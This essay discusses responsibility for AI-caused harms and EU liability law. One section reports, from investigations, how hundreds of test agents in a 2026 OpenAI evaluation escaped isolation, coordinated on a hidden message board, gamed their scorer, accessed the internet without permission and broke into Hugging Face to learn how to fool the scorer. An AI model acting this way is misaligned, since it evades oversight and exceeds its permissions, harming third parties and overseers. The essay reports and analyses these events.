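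The ratings matter more to philosophers who think that our blaming practices determine who is responsible. But even they need to distinguish a first reaction from a considered one. Someone who blamed Vasquez after seeing the video might blame Uber more after learning that it had switched off Volvo's braking system.

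## When hundreds of AI agents act together

The crash in Tempe involved one car, one operator and about six seconds. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents worked together for days and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task without a human directing each step. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing these agents, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

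### What the agents did

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents in ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It gave each agent its own task and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later examined the agents' messages and reasoning with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, where they left more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 of them joined the attack.

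The agents divided the work among themselves. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task but would give the others useful information. Other agents recruited for these experiments, sometimes with a good deal of pressure.

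METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The test's developers had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and disqualify them. They were trying to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool the scorer. OpenAI hadn't actually set up any such check.

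In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been trying to get the test's solutions. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, since many agents already had their answer and were confident that their task was impossible. Hiding the solutions more carefully therefore wouldn't have removed the motive.

The agents' reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group and because they tended to help their "peers". More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began soon took part.

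### What OpenAI had decided and noticed

OpenAI chose the test and the models, and deliberately left off the safeguards that normally stop its models from helping with dangerous hacking. It wanted to measure the most that the models could do. An experimental model that it never planned to release was responsible for most of the activity. In a later technical report, OpenAI described several warnings:

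- In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another, and some reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board, but the people on call advised that the run didn't have to stop.
- On 5 July, after a service that the agents shared had crashed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July.
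- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). So for several days the company had nobody to ask for an explanation.

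California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Whether the attack was foreseeable depends on how specifically we describe it. After 5 July, OpenAI knew that agents skilled at hacking had already escaped some of their limits, and it could have expected others to try, though nobody could have predicted that these agents would attack this company to learn about a scorer.

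### Who configured and watched the test

On the context-dependent approach, OpenAI is the obvious candidate for responsibility because it made, deployed and operated the agents. It had control, since it could have stopped the run on 27 June or waited longer before resuming on 7 July. It also had much of the relevant knowledge.

Leaving off the safeguards wasn't necessarily wrong, because the test couldn't have measured the models' full abilities with the safeguards on. But it made careful monitoring more important. OpenAI says the monitoring system it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had that system running within weeks, which suggests it could have had something similar in July.

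It is much harder to say who within OpenAI was responsible. One team saw something in May, the people on call saw something in June, and others investigated in July. OpenAI says that the leaders of its incident response didn't realise in early July that the message board existed or what the agents' communication meant. If the people on call hadn't heard what the team saw in May, and nobody had told the leaders what was seen in June, each group has at least a partial excuse. The company as a whole may have known enough to stop the test, although no individual employee knew enough.

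Looking at individual agents doesn't help much either. If any one of the 700 had refused to take part, the attack would probably still have gone ahead, so most of them would have a low degree of responsibility on Chockler and Halpern's measure. A few made discoveries that hundreds of others then used, but with so many agents searching, another might have made the same discoveries a little later. In any case, if the agents aren't moral agents, this only explains how the attack worked.

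### Why so many agents joined

A structuralist would ask what made the attack likely, starting with what the agents had learned to do. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software found the original, copied it, and was rewarded. Such cheating became more common as training went on. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes that this taught them to look for other ways to communicate.

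The test gave the agents more reason to cheat. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also let some agents work for far longer than its customers can, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the board.

OpenAI had incentives too. After the break-in, it said it was introducing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". Presumably the looser controls had made research faster, while Hugging Face bore part of the risk without having agreed to it.

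The main outside check came after the break-in and on OpenAI's terms. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate, whereas the NTSB didn't need Uber's invitation to investigate the crash in Tempe. OpenAI also set the dates the two groups could examine and could remove confidential information from their report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without disclosure. The groups agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how the behaviour had arisen in training. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations that would cover how such behaviour arises and whether a developer's planned remedies would work.

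A structural explanation can also become an excuse. OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. These did combine to cause the attack, but OpenAI had made the models persistent on purpose and had known about the messages since May. A structuralist therefore still has to say who allowed these conditions to combine.

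Responsibility is harder to assign here because the agents built part of the arrangement themselves. If we divide responsibility by position, the agent that gave out the assignments should get a large share, but it can't be held accountable. Someone else has to take on that share, and the structuralist approach has no agreed rule for deciding who.

### Human intention at every layer

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* argues that we can always trace what a machine does to human intentions, which shape the machine at five layers. People choose the goal it learns to pursue, train it, deploy it, give it instructions, and watch over it afterwards. Their responsibility depends on how specifically they intended the result and whether they should have foreseen that kind of harm. A developer doesn't choose each thing a model does, but influences what it might do and how likely it is to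 do it, just as someone who makes a die chooses how many sides it has but not which number comes up.

The paper uses the Hugging Face break-in as an example. An operator disabled the safety controls and gave a model the sole task of scoring well, and the model found that hacking another company was a way to do so. OpenAI made most of the decisions at all five layers, so the rule clearly points to OpenAI. It is less helpful for deciding which people there were responsible.

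Tracing an act to someone's intention is also different from showing that they intended the act. The paper quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought that people intend the means they choose to achieve their ends. But attacking Hugging Face was the agents' means, not OpenAI's. OpenAI's intentions explain why the agents were trying to pass a test. Whether OpenAI is responsible for how they tried depends mostly on what it could have foreseen and prevented, which the context-dependent approach already considers.

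According to the paper, the chain from human intention to a machine's behaviour would break only if the machine replaced its goals with new ones that didn't derive from any human's, and no existing system can do that. Even the agents that risked their own tasks for the group were still trying to get good scores for one another, and OpenAI had trained them to cooperate.

The paper's proposal for dealing with opaque models is more useful in practice. If a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, a court would presume the system was defective unless the company showed it had taken adequate care. This would be fairer to Hugging Face than the usual rule, because OpenAI has most of the records of what its agents did and why.

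### Everyone whose judgment the model carries

*The Conscience Fallacy* draws on Latour's networks to trace responsibility to more people. It argues that a model's judgment comes from those who produced its training data, ranked its answers and wrote the principles it follows. Others decide how capable a model can become before it needs more safeguards. Saying that a model "went rogue" hides the role of all these people. This reverses Elish's moral crumple zone, because blaming the machine protects the humans.

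The paper points out that in most institutions, several people are involved in a serious decision, and one may notice another's mistake. But copies of the same model share the same flaws, so adding more of them provides little protection. This may be one reason so few of the agents on the message board stayed out of the attack.

*The Conscience Fallacy* also recommends that incident reports cover who made the decisions as well as what the model did. The seven questions METR agreed on with OpenAI covered matters such as which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. None was about who let the test continue on 27 June, and we know of that decision because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

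People aren't responsible for a model's judgment merely because it can be traced back to them. Someone who wrote a web page about computer security ten years ago isn't to blame for the break-in, just as the job applicants whose CVs Amazon's program may have learned from aren't to blame for its discrimination. The paper accepts this and proposes holding people and institutions accountable according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. By that standard, responsibility falls mainly on OpenAI and its staff, as it did under the context-dependent approach.

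The paper is less convincing when it says that a model goes rogue because it meets a situation people didn't foresee. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds, so their training had evidently taught them where the limit was but failed to make them respect it.

### The Accountability Horizon

All these arguments assume that we can divide responsibility among individuals if we look hard enough. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present a theorem on which this is sometimes impossible. They consider groups of humans and AI agents, in which each member can have a share of the responsibility for each type of outcome. They think a legitimate way of assigning these shares must satisfy four axioms:

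1. **Attributability:** a member has a share only if its action affected the probability of the outcome.
2. **Foreseeability Bound:** a member's share is no greater than the probability of the outcome given its action and what it knew at the time.
3. **Non-Vacuity:** at least one member's share reaches a fixed minimum, which is greater than zero.
4. **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to groups with a feedback loop containing both humans and AI agents, such as a trader and a program that react to each other. For each AI agent in such a loop, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply the probability that it does something its human supervisor would not approve by a measure, from 0 to 1, of how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let A be the lowest of these products, and let n be the number of members in the smallest loop. The theorem states that if A is greater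 than 1 − 1/n, no assignment of shares satisfies all four axioms. They call 1 − 1/n the Accountability Horizon.

The proof assumes that each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of what a human would want and what the agent chooses by itself, that members can foresee an outcome only if they affect it, and that the loop settles into a stable pattern. There is an outcome that only the n members of the smallest loop affect, so by Attributability only they can have shares in it. None of them can foresee it with a probability greater than 1 − A, because each has to guess what an autonomous agent will do. Their shares therefore add up to at most n(1 − A). If A is above the horizon, this total is less than 1, which contradicts Completeness. The proof doesn't need Non-Vacuity.

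For example, the horizon for a loop of three is 2/3. If A is 0.7, each member's share can be at most 0.3, so the shares add up to at most 0.9 and at least a tenth of the responsibility is unassigned. If officials review what AI programs write but the programs never react to the officials, there is no loop and the theorem doesn't apply.

Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that organisations with highly autonomous agents must either make the agents less autonomous, leave some responsibility unassigned, or hold people responsible for more than they caused or could foresee. More audits wouldn't help unless they also made the agents less autonomous.

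The step about foresight is doubtful, because people can be almost sure of an outcome without being able to predict what any agent will do. The hospital manager, for example, could be almost sure that the scan-reading tool would miss some tumours without knowing which. If all three members of a loop could foresee a harm with a probability of 0.9, they could each take a third of the responsibility without exceeding the Foreseeability Bound, however autonomous the agents were. The proof therefore works only for sufficiently unlikely outcomes.

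The members of a loop are also rarely the only ones who can affect an outcome, since someone outside it can often switch the system off. Another reason the theorem doesn't fit the Hugging Face break-in very well is that the agents were mostly reacting to one another during the attack, with no human in the loop.

Another difficulty is that the theorem lets AI agents bear shares of the responsibility. If they can't, because they aren't moral agents, then in a loop with one human and two AI agents, the human would have to bear all of it. But on Tibebu and Shemtaga's reasoning, her share can't exceed 1 − A. The axioms would then conflict as soon as both agents had any autonomy, so the horizon would be zero.

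### Which axiom to give up

Someone who takes the context-dependent approach should reject the Foreseeability Bound. If a man loads one of a revolver's six chambers, points the gun at someone and pulls the trigger, he foresees a death with a probability of only 1/6, but he is fully responsible if the gun fires. The knowledge condition requires that he knew enough to have a strong reason not to pull the trigger. It doesn't limit his responsibility to the probability he foresaw.

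They could instead keep the bound and give up Completeness. Köhler, for instance, thinks some harm is simply an accident, even when people knew there was a small risk. Kiener would object to Completeness because he thinks several people can each be answerable for the whole of a harm.

Structuralists have other options. Floridi would drop the Foreseeability Bound, because his default rule doesn't require foresight. Others might replace Attributability with a weaker axiom that requires only that the group as a whole affected the outcome. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that this would remove the impossibility. But they also assume that members can foresee an outcome only if they affect it. The Foreseeability Bound would therefore still give everyone outside the loop a share of zero, so a structuralist would have to relax both axioms.

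Young would probably reject Completeness as well, because the responsibility she has in mind is a joint task whose shares don't have to add up to 1.

### Responsible for the fact that no one is

Some computer scientists accept that there can be a responsibility gap and ask who is responsible for it. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) count someone as responsible for a harm only if she could have guaranteed that it wouldn't happen, whatever the others did.

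*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) illustrates a responsibility gap with decisions about clemency for prisoners on death row. In many American states, a prisoner escapes execution only if both a board and the governor support clemency, and the board decides first. Suppose the board refuses, the prisoner is executed, and he later turns out to have been innocent. The governor couldn't have saved him, because the board had already refused. The board couldn't have guaranteed his survival, because the governor might have refused too. So by the paper's definition, neither is responsible.

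But the board could have guaranteed that someone would be responsible. If it had supported clemency, the governor could have saved the prisoner, and would have been responsible for the death if he had refused. The board is therefore responsible for the gap in responsibility. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. Higher orders are also possible. For example, if nobody reviews a conference paper because the chair didn't assign a reviewer, the chair has second-order responsibility, but if the chair was ill and nobody had appointed a replacement, we have to look for someone with third-order responsibility.

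Jiang and Naumov prove that this search always succeeds if the group could have avoided the harm and its n members each make one decision, in a fixed order and knowing all the earlier decisions. Someone then has responsibility of order n or lower. The last person is responsible if she could still have prevented the harm. If she couldn't, we work back towards the first person to find whoever took that possibility away.

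The gap can remain if people decide at the same time. If the board and the governor had voted simultaneously, neither could have guaranteed that the other would be responsible, and considering higher orders of responsibility wouldn't change this. OpenAI's agents were in a similar position because hundreds of them were acting at once.

Even a successful search may not give the answer we wanted. Most people would say that the board was responsible for the prisoner's death, not just for the fact that no one else can be held responsible for it. The definition doesn't give this result, largely because it requires that the board could have guaranteed the prisoner's survival. If the governor would have supported clemency, the prisoner died because the board refused, and Chockler and Halpern would give the board a degree of responsibility of 1.

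The idea is more useful for OpenAI's staff, who made their decisions one after another. They don't quite meet the conditions of the proof, because some of them apparently didn't know what others had seen or decided. But someone at OpenAI could have made sure that one person received all the warnings and had the authority to stop a test. Whoever could have arranged this after the first warnings in May has something like second-order responsibility, even if everyone who dealt with a single alarm had a good excuse. OpenAI now plans to centralise its incident response.

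## Using both approaches at once

The two approaches may not conflict, because they may answer different questions. OpenAI can centralise its incident response without deciding who was to blame for letting the test continue on 27 June. Someone who blames a particular employee for that decision can still agree that the company needed a better way to handle alarms.

### A division of labour

On this view, we look at the facts of the particular use to decide who is to blame for a harm, and at the arrangement in which the machine was used to decide who has to prevent further harms. Young's model already works roughly this way, since she separated the search for culprits from the task of changing an unjust process.

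Van de Poel and Sand explain why blame and forward-looking responsibility could follow different rules. We can fairly blame people only for what they controlled when they acted. But someone may take on a task before she has the control it requires, and then try to gain that control, as Nelson Mandela and Greta Thunberg did. A new hospital director could commit herself to reducing missed tumours before she has any influence over the ministry's fee per scan. This argument applies only to people who volunteer. A structuralist who assigns the task to someone still has to show that that person could make a difference.

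Van de Poel and Sand describe such a task using an account by the political theorist Robert Goodin. A person who has to see to something must make sure that some process will bring it about, check from time to time that the process is working, and change it if it isn't. She needn't do the work herself, and the process may still fail even if she does all three. If the director counts the missed tumours every month and slows the work down when the number rises, she has fulfilled her responsibility even if another patient's tumour goes unnoticed. Perhaps nobody is to blame for that miss, but she still has to find out whether the process needs another change.

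### When the arrangement is an excuse

The division of labour fails when the arrangement gives someone an excuse. Suppose a radiologist in one of the poor districts has two minutes for each scan, signs one after ten seconds, and overlooks a tumour. She says the quota made proper checks impossible, but her managers say she had another 110 seconds. Both sides are arguing about blame, and a disciplinary panel has to decide between them.

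In those districts, 36 of every 1,000 tumours go undiagnosed, compared with 20 in rich districts, where radiologists have more time. If the patients and radiologists are otherwise similar, the lack of time accounts for 16 of the 36, or about 44%. The panel then knows the quota's average effect, but not what this radiologist could have done. To judge that, it should compare her with colleagues under the same quota. If most of them would have spotted this tumour within two minutes, the quota is a poor excuse. If hardly any would have, she was careless, but her carelessness probably made no difference to the patient. If all her colleagues now routinely sign after ten seconds, the panel needs to know what they catch when they use the full two minutes.

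The context-dependent approach should therefore decide how much blame she deserves, but the panel can't apply it properly without studying the arrangement.

The panel should also ask who was supposed to make her job possible. Sattlegger, van den Hoven and Bharosa (2022), in *Designing for Responsibility*, call this a "meta-task responsibility", the duty to ensure that others have the knowledge, freedom and capacity to do theirs. They apply the idea to a scandal in which the Dutch government used a self-learning program to screen applications for childcare benefits. Its risk indicators included income and citizenship. Officials made families repay tens of thousands of euros over errors as small as a missing signature, and the government eventually resigned.

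Officials who rely on such a program for what they know about an applicant have no independent grounds for overruling it. Sattlegger and colleagues think these officials therefore have a duty to find out beforehand whether the program is acceptable, and to check more carefully the more damage its mistakes could do. The designers must build the program so that officials can meet their obligations.

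This makes the conflict over the radiologist less stark. If the quota excuses her, the panel can then ask who had the duty to give her enough time. That person may be to blame, but a manager who begged the ministry for money and got none may have an excuse too.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, combine the approaches more systematically. They argue that people who discuss "the" responsibility gap usually have only blame in mind, and that AI can leave four different things missing. All four could occur in the quota hospital:

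| Gap | What is missing | In the quota hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | The radiologist lacked time, and her managers didn't know what the pace was costing |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another | The radiologist can't tell a patient why the tool marked his scan as clear |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | The ministry can't defend the use of the tool because its maker keeps the results secret |
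| Active responsibility | People who know they must prevent harm and are able and motivated to do it | The maker's engineers consider the tool's accuracy but not how fast people will have to check it |

Active responsibility is forward-looking, while the other three are backward-looking. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci still treat them together, because closing one gap can help to close another. For example, if an army trains a commander to understand that a weapon is unpredictable, and makes sure she knows her duty to prevent unlawful deaths, others can fairly blame her for using it recklessly, even if nobody has made the weapon explainable. But an explanation given months after an accident may not show that anyone could have prevented it.

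They also deny that learning machines created the problem. Large bureaucracies can leave nobody to blame even when their computers follow fixed rules.

### Meaningful human control

Their remedy is "meaningful human control", an idea that started in debates about autonomous weapons. In the version Santoni de Sio developed with the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, the whole socio-technical system must meet two conditions, called tracking and tracing, but no one has to steer the machine.

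The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts around it. The machine needn't understand those reasons, because the people working with it can supply the response. When a scan is blurred, a radiologist has a reason to look longer, since the patient may have a tumour that the tool can't detect. She does so in the hospital where she has time, but in the quota hospital a blurred scan gets the same two minutes as any other. If the ministry cuts its fee, however, the quota hospital's managers speed everyone up. The quota hospital therefore tracks the ministry's reasons better than the doctors'.

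The tracing condition is that for each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design or use meets two requirements. She must know enough about what the system can and can't do. She must also understand that others may hold her to account for it, and be able to do what her role demands. The quota hospital's radiologist knows the tool's error rate and her duty to the patient, but she doesn't have time to fulfil that duty. Her managers could slow the work down, but they don't know how many tumours are missed because of the pace. If nobody else meets both requirements, the tracing condition fails. The hospital could satisfy it by letting radiologists set doubtful scans aside, which would also improve tracking, or by giving the managers monthly figures on missed tumours.

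When the two approaches lead to different conclusions about blame, the context-dependent one takes precedence because of the tracing condition. Blaming someone who couldn't have done better makes her a scapegoat, whatever her position in the system. The structuralist approach determines what the hospital must change, because tracking and tracing are conditions on the whole arrangement.

Critics can object that the tracking condition doesn't settle whose reasons are relevant. The ministry wants cheap scans so that more people can have one, the radiologists want more time for each scan, and patients want both. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would reply that mapping everyone's reasons is meant to reveal such conflicts so that managers, designers and policy-makers can deal with them. The two also want the public to have a say.

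This is why Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject a proposal by the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI to bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse when no one is to blame, and we accept this if everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept blameless failures of AI if the risk is fairly shared and the failure rate is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but worry that engineers would end up deciding which ones. Courts used to largely let doctors decide what counted as negligent medicine, but have moved away from this because professional opinion can be biased or too conservative. This is a sensible reply about who should take part in the decision, but it leaves open how many missed tumours to accept in exchange for scanning more people.

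### A map of who is responsible for what

Porter and colleagues draw a diagram of who is responsible for what, rather than looking for a single verdict. Each arrow runs from a person, an institution or an AI system to a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence they are responsible for, and its label gives one of the four senses of "responsible". An arrow from an AI system may show that the system caused something or had a certain task, but never that it is morally or legally responsible.

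The main example is a crewless cargo ship, which an operator steers from a control room on shore. She sees that it is about to hit another ship, but the connection fails before she can change course, and the cargo ship switches to autonomous mode. Heavy rain and salt on the camera lenses prevent the software from classifying the other ship in time. The other ship's crew expect the cargo ship to follow the rules for avoiding collisions and realise too late that it won't, and several of them die.

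The first arrows show causes. The communications provider failed to keep the connection working, so the operator sent no signal. Somebody failed to keep the cameras clear, and the manufacturer had judged the collision-avoidance software safe to install. The software then failed to identify the ship ahead. Porter and colleagues deliberately don't rank these causes.

The next step is to consider roles. The communications provider, the operator, the owner and the companies that made the ship, its cameras and its software all had legal duties that bear on the collision, while the software itself had only tasks.

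The arrows for legal liability show who might have to pay or face prosecution. It could be extremely hard to trace the software's failure to a particular company's mistake, so a lawyer for the families may concentrate on the cameras. In the example, the families win a product liability claim against the ship's manufacturer. Their win doesn't necessarily mean the manufacturer is most to blame, since a lawyer has good reason to choose the claim that is easiest to prove.

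The last arrows show moral responsibility. The operator isn't responsible for failing to send a signal, because she had no connection. But if she could have warned the other crew some other way and didn't, the diagram needs a new arrow from her to the deaths. The owner could probably have had the cameras cleaned, and could have foreseen that dirty lenses would make a collision more likely. The manufacturer could have refused to approve the software, but it's less clear whether it could have foreseen this kind of failure.

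This method, too, uses the context-dependent approach to decide who deserves blame, because each moral arrow depends on what the person or institution could control and know. The rest of the diagram shows who else to consider, and it may reveal that someone lacked control because her task was too demanding.

One objection is that a diagram of a real accident would be too complicated to use. Porter and colleagues reply that people have to start somewhere unless they give up on assigning responsibility altogether. A diagram at least lets them say exactly what is unclear, such as whether anyone had stated a task properly or whether a harm fell within someone's legal duty. This is a fair answer, but to keep the ship diagram readable, they leave out the lawmakers, regulators and certification bodies that a structuralist would most want to include.

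*Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence* (2022) raises the broader concern that talk of responsibility obscures how complex moral situations are. Separating the senses of "responsibility" removes some of the confusion, but even a complete diagram wouldn't show whether the owner should have sent a crewless ship to sea at all.

### What European law requires

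The European Union divides responsibility by law. Its AI Act gives different duties to deployers and "providers", the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name. Its revised Product Liability Directive determines when manufacturers must compensate people for defective products. Much of this isn't in force yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the Act's dates, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) covers the directive.

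| Rules | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The AI Act's original bans, for example on social scoring | In force since February 2025 |
| Most of the Act's other rules, except those for high-risk systems | In force since August 2026 at the latest |
| Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
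| Revised Product Liability Directive | Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026 |
| Proposed AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn |

The Act's duty to provide competent human oversight is one of the rules for high-risk systems, and National Law Review lists medical devices among the products whose rules now start in August 2028. Because of this postponement, the Act doesn't stop the quota hospital from giving its radiologist two minutes per scan until then. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes it to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. The regulation also weakens a duty that already applied. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now only have to take measures to support this.

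The Act's ban on AI that makes realistic intimate images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026, divides responsibility between providers and deployers. Providers break the law if they sell a system for this purpose, or if they sell one without reasonable precautions when such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. Deployers break it only if they use a system to make such images, not if the system produces one by accident. So a provider has to anticipate how people might use its system, while a deployer's responsibility depends on what it was trying to do in a particular case.

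An organisation's position can also change with its conduct. Mills (2026) writes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a deployer takes on a provider's obligations if it puts its own brand on someone else's system, substantially modifies the system, or repurposes it for a high-risk use.

### Who pays

The revised directive extends manufacturers' strict liability for defective products to software, including AI. It also gives victims of opaque machines some help in proving their claims. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence in a form others can understand. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove.

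A manufacturer can still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when it released the product. This defence brings back part of the knowledge condition, and could help the maker of a learning machine that did something unprecedented. But member states may depart from it. Finland plans to continue excluding the defence, while Germany keeps it for most products.

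The new rules cover only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and many countries have been slow to adopt them. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished adopting them. By 4 December, Austria's government still hadn't put a bill before parliament, as Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

When the approaches conflict over compensation, the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) follows the structuralist one for manufacturers, who pay because of their position even if they were careful. The context-dependent approach mostly applies to deployers, since the directive leaves claims based on fault or contract to national law. This could make it hard for the quota hospital's patients to get compensation. If the tool misses only as many tumours as its maker disclosed, a court may decide that it isn't defective. A patient would then have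 to show that the hospital was at fault, and the hospital would say that the ministry's fee left it no choice. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made fault easier to prove in some cases involving AI.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", the belief that new liability rules are enough. A rich company may simply pay damages, and a company that takes dangerous risks without causing provable harm pays nothing. Defenders of the European approach can reply that the directive is only half of that approach, because the AI Act imposes duties before anyone gets hurt. This reply is good in principle but will be weak until the rules for high-risk systems apply. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of those systems, dismisses this year's changes as mostly a way to gain time.

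Neither law deals well with harm during testing. Hugging Face probably could not have used the directive against OpenAI, because the model behind most of the attack was never on the market. The directive also covers harm to people but not lost money (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents, some during testing, have renewed calls for AI-specific liability rules. In October, members of the European Parliament were split over whether to bring them back (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).
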